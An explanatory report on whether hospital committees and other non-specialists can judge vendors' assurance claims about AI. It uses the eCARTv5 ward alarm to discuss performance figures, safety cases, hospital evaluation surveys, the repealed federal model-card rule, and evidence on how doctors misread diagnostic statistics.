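# Can operators without machine-learning expertise judge assurance claims about their AI?

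## What is an assurance claim, and what would it mean to judge one?

An assurance claim is a statement, offered with evidence, that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. Developers of AI systems make such claims to regulators and to operators, the organisations that will run the systems, such as hospitals and power utilities. The people who must accept or reject the claims are often non-specialists. They may be experts in medicine, engineering or law, but they have no training in machine learning, the technique of fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand.

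Suppose a vendor offers a mid-sized hospital an alarm that monitors adults on the ordinary wards and warns when a patient is likely to die or need intensive care within a day. The vendor provides a performance report, a safety case and a certificate. A committee made up of a chief nurse, two physicians, a lawyer and the head of IT has an hour to decide whether to accept the offer.

### The parts of a claim

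The committee is invented, but alarms like this are on the market. One of them, eCARTv5, made by the San Francisco company AgileMD, turns vital signs, laboratory results and patient details into a score from 0 to 100. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale in June 2024, and Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, reproduces the clearance documents. You can assemble a full claim from them: version 5 of the alarm, used on adults on general wards, predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.835 (95% confidence interval 0.834 to 0.835), measured on 1,769,461 past hospital stays. AUROC measures how well a model ranks true cases above others, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

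That sentence has five parts: a property, an exact version, conditions of use, evidence, and a degree of confidence. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for assurance, similarly defines a claim as a true-false statement about the limits on a property's value. The claim also includes limits on the uncertainty, and the conditions and period for which it holds. Evidence is the data used in an argument to support the claim.

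The AUROC changes a lot when the claim is about a different property. For death alone, on the same hospital stays, it is 0.923. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, but it would be the wrong one for a hospital that also wanted warning of transfers to intensive care. Neither AUROC is the share of alarms that are correct. Of the scores that crossed the lower of the two default thresholds, 9.0% came before a death or transfer within the day.

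The version matters nearly as much. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, ran versions 2 and 5 on the same patients and got AUROCs of 0.775 and 0.834, respectively. Although the two share a name, version 2 is a logistic regression simple enough to calculate on a spreadsheet, while version 5 combines many decision trees. A hospital still running version 2 therefore cannot rely on results for version 5.

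A claim may hold only under certain conditions. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospital campuses of one health system in Connecticut. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of these scores, had an AUROC of 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another, where the patients were the oldest of the seven and went to intensive care most often. The pooled figure, 0.808, is too low for the first campus and too high for the second. Conditions can also exclude a group of patients entirely. AgileMD has no clearance for children, so the claim does not apply to a children's hospital.

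Judging a claim also means judging its evidence. Churpek and colleagues built the model on data from seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states. They tested it again on 205,946 later stays while the score was in live use, and the AUROC held at 0.828. If the 0.835 had instead come from the Illinois patients used to build the model, the same number would be almost no guide to performance at a new hospital, because a model can do well on cases it has already fitted.

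Confidence is the part most easily misread. An interval of 0.834 to 0.835 accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled, though it looks like near-certainty. The AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems in the study, a spread about 65 times as wide as the interval, and a committee considering the model for its own wards should look at that spread. If the 0.835 had come from a pilot with twenty deteriorating patients, the interval would have been roughly 0.73 to 0.94. That range includes the 0.766 that Churpek and colleagues found for the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, so the hospital could not tell whether the model was better. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single number can express confidence. They want evaluators to also weigh the argument itself, the specific reasons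 it might fail (which they call defeaters), and the risks that remain despite everyone's best efforts.

### Four kinds of document

The committee receives claims in documents, and the kinds of document differ in who writes them, who they are written for, and what work remains to be done. Experiments are needed to find out how well non-specialists cope with each kind.

A performance report gives measured results, and a model card is its short standard form, covering purpose, data, performance and limits. The developer writes it for buyers and users. AgileMD's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* is a typical card, with a version number, intended users and a list of settings to avoid. It also gives two AUROCs for the same version, 0.834 and 0.895, without explaining the difference. The lower figure comes from Churpek and colleagues, who counted every score in a stay. The higher comes from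 Edelson and colleagues, who drew one score at random from each stay, at a partly different set of hospitals. The reader has to find that out, decide which figure better reflects conditions on the ward, and work out how many alarms the nurses can answer.

Engineers write verification reports mostly for other engineers and for certifiers. A report records checks, which may be tests or mathematical proofs, that a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a claim about "something measured" (the tests exercised the code to a set standard of coverage) and a claim about "something useful" (the code contains no unintended functions). Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of testing that a hospital lawyer will not have. The reader must also decide whether the specification requires the right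 behavior.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers call the general form, for any property, an assurance case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes its elements as a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough. Developers write it partly to satisfy themselves and partly for the evaluators who will recommend or refuse deployment. One step in the alarm's case might be that a missed patient comes to no extra harm, because nurses keep up their usual rounds. The reader has to judge whether nurses will still do so once the alarm is in use. Following the format doesn't ensure a sound case, because ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), the part of the standard that covers assurance cases, sets minimum requirements for structure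 and contents but none for the quality of those contents. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to write a convincing case for a finished machine-learning system, since such systems lack the designed structure that would give reasons to believe the claim.

A certificate is a certifying body's statement that a product, process or organisation met a named standard, and it is for people who will not repeat the examination. The reader has to find out what it covers and how much the standard demands. FDA clearance does a similar job for a buyer. The FDA found the eCARTv5 alarm "substantially equivalent" to devices already legally on the market. The main comparison was with a product trained on intensive-care patients to predict failing breathing or circulation, and AgileMD submitted performance data to cover the difference. Clearance is not a finding that the alarm will help patients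 at a particular hospital. Other certificates concern the operator. The Joint Commission, which sets standards for American hospitals, has a new AI certification for health-care organisations, and Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reported the first award. According to Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, the Commission intends it for both major health systems and small rural clinics. A vendor who cites a customer's certificate of this kind has offered no evidence about the alarm.

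### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification, or the system, does what its users need. ISO/IEC/IEEE similarly distinguish confidence that a system "as specified, meets real-world needs" from confidence that the system as built and operated meets its specification.

The alarm can meet its specification without doing what the hospital needs. It calculates scores only from vital signs that a registered nurse has confirmed in the record, and engineers can verify that it does so every time. But if nurses on a night shift confirm readings two hours late, the warning will also come two hours late. The specification also defines "deterioration" as death or transfer to intensive care, which is open to the same kind of doubt because transfers depend partly on whether a bed is free. A hospital short of beds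 will count some very sick patients as stable.

Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, but some had been traced to faulty system requirements that the software then carried out. This suggests that the greater danger lies in the requirements, in AI as well as in aviation. But while airliner software has written requirements for what each function must do, nobody can write down the correct score for every patient, which is why AgileMD trained a model. Strict verification therefore covers only the software around the model, and measured performance is the nearest substitute for the model itself. That puts more weight on validation, where a chief nurse knows things that the developer does not.

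The medical literature uses "validation" more narrowly, to mean measuring a model's accuracy on patients whose data were not used to train it. Accuracy is only part of whether a system does what its users need, so a committee would be wrong to read "externally validated" as "suitable for us".

### A test of meaningful judgement

To judge an assurance claim meaningfully, a committee must do more than read the papers, ask a few questions and vote. It must meet three requirements, each of which an outsider could check. Its members must be able to state the developer's claim in their own words, including all five parts. They must be more likely to accept a sound claim than an unsound one. And they must be able to act on their verdict by refusing, asking for more, or attaching conditions such as a trial on two wards.

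A claim is sound, for this purpose, if the system really has the stated property in the setting where the operator will use it, and the evidence supports saying so. Approving a claim that is in fact unsound is a false acceptance. The second condition then comes down to a subtraction:

P(accept given sound) − P(accept given unsound)

The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose vendors bring 100 claims to three committees, and 80 of the claims are sound.

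| Committee | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | Verdicts correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 20% | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Discriminates | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86% | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

The committee that approves every claim is right four times in five, even though it doesn't distinguish good claims from bad ones. The discriminating committee is right only slightly more often. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate gives Youden's index, a standard summary of a diagnostic test. eCARTv5 has an index of about 0.45 at its lower threshold.

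The subtraction treats refusing a good alarm and approving a bad one as equally serious mistakes. Few hospitals would agree, so the rate of false acceptance needs to be reported separately. The share of approvals that are mistaken also depends on how many of the claims are unsound. With the mix in the table, about one in thirteen of the discriminating committee's approvals is a mistake. If half the claims on the market were unsound, the same committee, with the same skill, would be wrong in a quarter of its approvals.

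A hospital can rarely get these numbers from ordinary practice, because it sees few claims and may never learn which were unsound. Measuring them takes an experiment in which somebody knows the answers, usually because they planted the flaws. Asking committee members how much they trust an alarm is no substitute, because the committee that approves everything would report high trust. Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Trustworthy Algorithms*, credits the philosopher Onora O'Neill with the point that organisations should aim to demonstrate trustworthiness, not to increase trust.

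For the third condition, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish by writing a "sentencing statement". In it they explain how they understand the system and the problems it raises, say how good they think the case is, and state whether the system should be deployed. A committee that could not write this statement has probably failed at an earlier step.

### Judging the claim without knowing the engineering

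None of the three conditions requires the committee to know how a decision tree works. Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* separates claims made by an algorithm (this patient is at risk) from claims made about it (its warnings are accurate). People can check a claim about a system even when they cannot inspect the system itself. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published the structure, parameters or training of its index. Edelson and colleagues could still show that the index ranked patients less well than the hand-calculated National Early Warning Score, by comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone could explain how it worked.

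Edelson and colleagues are experts in this kind of measurement, so their study shows only that someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other, not that a lay committee has the kind it needs. Some useful checks, though, require little more than careful reading. For example, a reader can see that AgileMD is listed among the affiliations of the study in which AgileMD's alarm came first. Churpek and colleagues also write that version 5 ranked patients best at every hospital they studied, but their own table puts version 2 slightly ahead, by 0.812 to 0.807, in the largest of the three health systems. The way they pooled the hospitals might explain the discrepancy, or the table may contain an error. A careful reader who knows no machine learning can notice it and ask the vendor.

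Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view of professional evaluators. They expect an evaluator to understand why the system has the claimed property and to probe where they have doubts, but not to redo the developers' work or be an expert in every subject the case touches on.

Some grasp of how a model works may still help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a model and the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. Rare events are a more serious reservation. Of the stays that Edelson and colleagues studied, 4.6% ended in death on the ward or included a transfer to intensive care, so outcomes accumulate quickly and can settle a dispute about accuracy. A utility that wants to know whether a control system will black out a region once in thirty years cannot wait for the data. It has to rely much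 more on reasoning about how the system works, which makes a reader who cannot follow the engineering far more dependent on someone who can.

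## What expertise do hospitals, utilities and regulators have, and what do they check now?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report that at least some of their models have been checked. The figures come from an American Hospital Association survey that the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) funds and analyses. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024 (n = 2,080), up from 66% a year earlier. The term covers any statistical model that classifies people or scores their risk, including ward alarms like eCARTv5 and much simpler formulas. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at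 least some models after putting them into service.

One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and 51% of hospitals responded. ONC weighted the answers to correct for the kinds of hospital that tend not to reply, but this cannot correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had nothing good to report.

Among users, 15% answered "don't know" on accuracy, 21% on bias and 18% on monitoring. Since 82% had tested something for accuracy, only about 3% can have said they had tested nothing. Most hospitals that did not report an accuracy test therefore did not know whether one had been done, even though the survey had gone to the person who knew most about the hospital's computing.

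Respondents also said who was accountable for evaluating models. The most common answer was a dedicated AI committee (66%), followed by department heads (60%), a committee for clinical decision support (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Three-quarters named more than one of these. The options did not include a statistician or data scientist, though some of the committees surely have one. None of the questions on predictive AI covered training in machine learning, so ONC's data don't show whether the people responsible have that expertise.

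### Why one study found 82% and another 61%

A study in *Health Affairs*, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, is less reassuring. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Most of the gap between these figures and the earlier ones comes from how the researchers counted. Hospitals reported what share of their models had been through each test, and ONC published both a lenient and a strict count.

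| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's figures are close to the strict count for 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which draws on similar survey questions, also counts a hospital as having evaluated its predictive AI only if the evaluation covered most or all of it. The remaining difference between 61% and 63% may come from how missing answers were handled.

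The strict count is the better guide to whether a particular model has been tested, because the 82% would include a hospital that had tested only one of its ten models. The strict count also shows an improvement between the two years that the lenient count does not show.

Use and testing of predictive AI vary widely between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, against 37% of independent hospitals. Among those users, 76% of system members and 41% of independents had tested for accuracy, and 62% and 31% had tested for bias. (ONC does not label the breakdown, but its figures fit the strict count.) Independent users were less likely to test, but a smaller share of independent hospitals used predictive AI, so about one hospital in five in each group used it without reporting that it had tested most of its models for accuracy.

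These percentages may reflect fewer separate judgements than they appear to. For-profit hospitals, of which 222 answered in 2024, reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias in both years, 85% in the first and 83% in the second. The most likely explanation is that the head offices of a few chains each answered for many hospitals. ONC's researchers attribute some large swings in AI use to decisions made at the hospital-system level.

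Nong and her colleagues also found that local testing was more common among hospitals that built their own models. They thought this was because building a model and evaluating one take similar expertise. Half of the hospitals using models had built some of their own, while four in five had models from the company that supplies their health-record software. Nong worries about hospitals that buy off-the-shelf models designed for patients unlike their own. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* raises the same concern, since a model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be worse for some patients than for others. The hospitals that most need to test a model locally are therefore often the least equipped to do it.

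### What a reported evaluation leaves open

A smaller and more recent set of interviews suggests that when hospitals say they "evaluate" AI, they don't always mean testing it in a dedicated environment. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarises interviews that the hospital group UPMC and KLAS Research held with 25 health-system executives. Of these, 23 (92%) said their organisations evaluate outside vendors' AI before using it. But only 11 of the 25 said they had a data platform or other environment in which to test it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a news report on the same interviews. So at least 12 organisations evaluate AI without a dedicated test environment, as far as their executives know.

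The executives' methods ranged from formal test cases, with sign-off from the business side, to small pilots. Some had the AI and a human do the same work and compared the results. Some said testing was difficult when the AI sat inside a vendor's platform, or when they could not easily run it on their own data. Since most hospitals get models from their record vendor, that difficulty is probably common. The executives also had no agreed measure of success, and they named limited resources, lack of time and a shortage of specialists as the main barriers to adopting AI.

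Twenty-five executives are too few to support a national percentage. UPMC also has an interest in the findings, because it has built a platform for testing AI and promotes it on the same page. The interviews are more useful for listing what a "yes" can mean than for measuring how common each meaning is.

In the federal survey, a "yes" on accuracy means that someone evaluated a model on data from the hospital or its parent system. That person could be a statistician who followed 20,000 admissions or a vendor's representative who presented a slide about 200 admissions. The survey had no questions about who ran the test, how many patients it covered, what result would have counted as a failure, or whether the hospital had ever turned a model down. A hospital that tested and approved every model would have a perfect record in these figures, so the surveys give no estimate of false acceptance.

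They also cover only predictive models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* describes the quick uptake of software that writes clinical notes from recordings of consultations. The federal survey gave two examples of accuracy measures, sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it correctly does not flag). Neither is an obvious way to score a written note, so a committee that has learned to check predictive models will have to learn a different way to check notes.

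Hospitals seem aware that they need more help. In June 2026, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described the replies to their request for views on AI. The health sector wanted support with governance and help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

### The rise and fall of a federal disclosure duty

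Later the same year, HHS withdrew one of the aids hospitals already had. ONC, which is part of HHS, runs a certification program for health-record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. A condition of certification therefore works much like a national rule, even though vendors join the program voluntarily.

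In January 2024 ONC published such a condition in a rule known as HTI-1. From January 1, 2025, vendors whose certified software supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. ONC had first proposed 14, and the final 31 fell into nine categories, according to Akin Gump's *ONC steps into AI regulation*. They included who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and the plan for maintaining it. The list was in effect a compulsory model card, partly based on the "Model Facts" label that the health-innovation team DIHI first created for an alarm called Sepsis Watch. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes that ONC cited the label several times. Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive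 tools.

ONC expected hospitals to use the cards to choose better tools. It estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone by steering buyers towards more sensitive models.

The duty will have lasted just under two years. ONC proposed to abolish it in December 2025 and did so in a final rule, HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026. The card requirement and the risk-management requirement both end on December 28. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving from the whole rule at $1.55 billion, mostly in compliance and testing costs for developers. ONC dropped some of its other proposed cuts. It had proposed to delete 34 of the program's 60 certification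 criteria, according to the California Attorney General's letter to ONC about the model cards (2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) counts 14 deletions in the final rule.

ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, lists two more: compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

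The evidence for the main reason is thin. The proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), cites a report from developers that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the cards while treating patients (ASTP/ONC was the office's name at the time). That report comes from an April 2025 letter of deregulatory suggestions from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to produce the cards. The letter was written less than four months after the duty began. The agency also relied on having "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a card, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one locally.

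The proposal's discussion of the cards cites no usage logs, hospital surveys or interviews with buyers to support that second point. Record software can generally log which screens its users open, so vendors may have had the data to settle the matter, but the agency does not report asking for it. ONC's 2024 hospital survey could not help, because it closed in September, before the duty started, and had no question about the cards. The agency was relying on a lack of evidence after less than a year and the word of an interested party. The developers may well be right about clinicians, though, since a nurse with six patients and an alarm sounding has no reason to look up where the training data came from.

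Many who commented on the proposal made a different objection. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority opposed removing the cards, and some argued that the real readers had always been the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. The radiologists' society RSNA (2026) told ONC that standard cards could help people select tools as well as use them. It wanted the cards to state the intended patients and exclusions, and the situations in which a tool is known to miss cases.

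This objection exposes a mismatch in the agency's case. In 2024 ONC justified the cards by saying they would help organisations and professionals decide whether to adopt a tool. In 2025 it declared that assumption incorrect, but the developers' report concerned the use of cards "during care delivery", which comes after the decision. If a committee read a card once, before signing a contract, this would hardly show in clinicians' behaviour. The commenters gave no count of committee readers either, at least in the accounts of their letters, so nobody has shown that the cards improved any purchase. Experiments on readers can answer the separate question of whether a committee would have understood the cards.

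Two other arguments in the proposal might have ended the cards even if every hospital committee had been reading them. First, vendors complained that the duty applied to them but not to the many other technology companies selling similar tools, and ASTP/ONC conceded that it lacked the legal authority to treat them all equally. Second, President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI risk and bias that the agency cited in 2024, and a new order called for a review of rules that hindered American dominance in AI. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and said that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

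After December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write them into purchase agreements and to demand them again with each model update. This is sensible advice for a large system with a legal department and several vendors competing for its business. An independent hospital probably has much less bargaining power, and it belongs to the group that reports the least testing of its own.

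### Utilities

None of these counts includes a power grid, a waterworks or a nuclear plant. Utilities do have official advice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise infrastructure owners to educate their staff about the risks of AI, consider the vendor's role, and keep testing models. Finding out how many utilities have the staff to do this would take a survey like ONC's, preferably with the questions about skills and refusals that ONC left out.

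The hospital results apply only partly to utilities. A utility that buys control software with built-in AI faces the same obstacle as a hospital whose alarm comes built into its record system, and small utilities may well lag behind large ones, as independent hospitals lag behind those in big systems. But the failures that matter most to a utility are too rare to test a model against. If a grid operator reported that it had "evaluated a model for accuracy", it would probably mean accuracy on ordinary days, which reveals little about how the model would perform in a regional blackout.

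### Regulators

Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. After December, the only federal safeguard left for those tools will be the rule against discrimination. A hospital that cannot check a claim about one of them may wrongly assume that a regulator has done so. The FDA did clear the alarm in the opening example, but a readmission score in the next window on the same screen may have had no federal review of its accuracy.

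The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to give its national authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, and the relevant risks and standards. Member states must also report to the European Commission every two years on whether those authorities have enough money and people. These requirements don't show that the authorities have actually hired the experts they need.

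ONC imposed a disclosure duty based on a forecast of billions in savings, then abolished it without having measured whether anyone used the disclosures. Neither decision required much knowledge of machine learning, but ONC lacked a plan from the start for finding out whether the policy worked.

Another federal agency shows how much a public body can learn through ordinary supervision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance program for older Americans, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. According to Nonalgorithmic, it complained of late decisions, denials that appeared to be wrong and a web portal that was not ready on time. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians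 reviewed the cases, so they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. An official can ask for figures like these and question a vendor about them without knowing how the model works, though they do not give an error rate, since the AI may be meant to pass doubtful requests to a person.

CMS did not publish any of this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released them in October 2026. Until then, hospitals in the six states could not have known that the government had found fault with most of the vendors deciding on their patients' requests.

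## Can non-specialists read performance figures and model cards?

A hospital that gets the 31 facts from its vendor still has to understand the numbers among them. Performance reports and model cards often use four measures that people tend to mix up if they don't work with them every day.

Sensitivity (the share of true cases caught), specificity (the share of patients without the condition who trigger no alarm) and positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) all depend on where the vendor sets the alarm's threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.835 means that the model ranks about five in six such pairs correctly.

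### A thousand patients

Suppose an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 (2%) will deteriorate. The alarm catches 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 patients. Nurses answer 116 alarms and find 18 patients deteriorating, so the positive predictive value is 18 ÷ 116, or 15.5%.

The vendor could truthfully call this alarm "90% accurate", because it is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients (the 18 it catches and the 882 it correctly leaves alone). A committee member could easily take that to mean that nine in ten alarms are real, when fewer than one in six is. An alarm that never went off would be more accurate, at 98%, because it would be right about all 980 patients who stay well.

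The false alarms are so numerous because there are so many healthy patients to flag by mistake. On a ward with sicker patients, the same alarm becomes much more believable:

| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, and the AUROC could be too. A committee that knows only the AUROC therefore cannot calculate how many false alarms its nurses will face. To do so, it needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it will use, and the share of its own patients who deteriorate.

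Whether 16% is good enough is a separate question that requires no statistics. If responding to an alarm means a two-minute visit to the bedside, six or seven visits for each patient in trouble may be worthwhile. A utility whose alarm shuts down a turbine would want a much higher share of its alarms to be real.

### Doctors and percentages

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gave almost the same problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session (*What are natural frequencies?*, 2011). In the problem, 1% of women in a region have breast cancer, and a mammogram flags 90% of them and 9% of the women without cancer. He asked the gynaecologists for the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 9%, but 60% of the gynaecologists put it at 80% to 90%, and another 19% put it at 1%.

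*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) reports interviews with 48 German doctors who had practised for an average of 14 years. Each doctor worked through four screening problems, two of which gave the figures as percentages. The doctors solved only 10% of the percentage problems. One of them, the director of a university clinic, mistakenly added the sensitivity to the false-positive rate.

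The wrong answers followed a pattern. In one problem, about bowel cancer, the right answer was about 5%, but the doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. About half answered either 50%, the test's sensitivity, or 47%, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (Gigerenzer and Edwards, 2003, *Simple tools for understanding risks*). Both mistakes ignore how rare the disease is and make the test look about ten times better than it is. A hospital committee that reasoned the same way would tend to approve alarms it should refuse.

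Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) found much the same in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a review of 24 studies published up to September 2013. In the 13 studies that reported the figure, 0% to 61% of participants correctly worked out the chance of disease after a test. Doctors did much better at recognising definitions, with 76% to 88% picking the right one for sensitivity from a list. So a committee member may be able to define every term on a model card and still draw the wrong conclusion from the numbers.

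A committee also cannot rely on its members to recognise when they don't understand a performance measure. In one study in the review, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. When the researchers interviewed those 13, only one could define any of the three terms.

Whiting and colleagues found no study that tested whether health professionals understood the AUROC. In one survey, fewer than 1% of doctors said they knew and used the curves from which it is calculated. Developers of medical AI often report the AUROC first, so the figure a committee is most likely to see first is also the one with the least evidence on whether readers understand it.

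### Counting patients instead

The thousand-patient example uses what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural frequencies. These are counts of people that start from the whole group and divide it up, so that the rarity of the condition is already in the numbers. The reader then has less arithmetic to do. With percentages, the positive predictive value of the alarm is

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10)

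and with counts it is 18 ÷ (18 + 98). When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave their 48 doctors problems in counts, the success rate rose from 10% to 46%. The clinic director solved both of his.

That is a large improvement, but larger bodies of evidence show lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) pooled 30 papers that compared the two formats. Its full analysis found average success rates of 4% with percentages and 24% with counts, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). The German doctors may have done better because an interviewer sat with them and asked them to write down their working. Drawing the numbers as a branching tree helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the success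 rates were 6% for percentages in text, 42% for counts in text, and 60% for a tree of counts.

Weber and colleagues wanted to know why three-quarters of people still fail with the easier format. They asked participants to write out their calculations and found that many had turned the counts back into percentages, probably because they had learned to do such problems that way at school.

Counts also lose much of their advantage when a problem has two stages. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the results of a single test and then of two positive tests in a row. With counts, 36.2% got the first problem right and 4.9% the second. Hospitals that follow an alarm with a second automated check to weed out false alarms face the two-test problem. For two tests,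 the students did slightly better (10.6%) with likelihood ratios, which give the factor by which a result raises or lowers the odds of disease. But they also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it in that format. A vendor could presumably make an alarm seem more accurate to a committee by reporting likelihood ratios.

The advantage of counts is also limited to problems where the reader must combine several figures. In 2011 Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz reported a trial that found frequencies were not the best way to present a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer replied that they had tested only simple frequencies, such as "20 in 1,000" people with diarrhoea instead of "2%", and agreed that these do not make calculation easier. A vendor can therefore leave a single risk as a percentage, but should give the committee counts for anything that depends on how common the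 condition is.

Short training seems to work. At the end of Gigerenzer's session, 87% of the gynaecologists could turn the percentages into counts and find the answer. He tested them immediately and reports no comparison group, so the 87% is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a better test, in which students learned either to draw up counts or to use the formula. Five weeks later, the typical student taught to use counts solved 90% of the problems, compared with 15% for the typical student taught the formula. A hospital could give its committee that kind of lesson.

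The experiments probably understate what a committee could manage, because its members have an hour, a spreadsheet and each other, and can ask the vendor for the positive predictive value instead of calculating it. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on formats and too little on the people who succeed. They point to evidence that mathematically trained people can do well even with percentages. If so, one member who is good at statistics could keep the committee from making the most common mistakes, even without knowing any machine learning.

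A spreadsheet helps less than it seems to, though. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (November 2026) attributes errors mainly to how people picture the problem before they do any arithmetic. For example, someone who believes that sensitivity is the share of alarms that are correct will enter the wrong number for it in the spreadsheet.

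Nearly all of these experiments used a few sentences of text, while a committee gets a whole document. *Current state*, a 2026 review of research on DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which lay readers received an entire expert report. Whether the expert gave the conclusion as a number, a phrase or a category did not significantly affect their assessments, although format had mattered in earlier studies with short extracts. Those readers were weighing evidence rather than calculating, so the two results can both be right. But a vendor who puts one clear table into a sixty-page report should not expect the gains that psychologists get with a single paragraph.

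### "Likely", "rare" and other words

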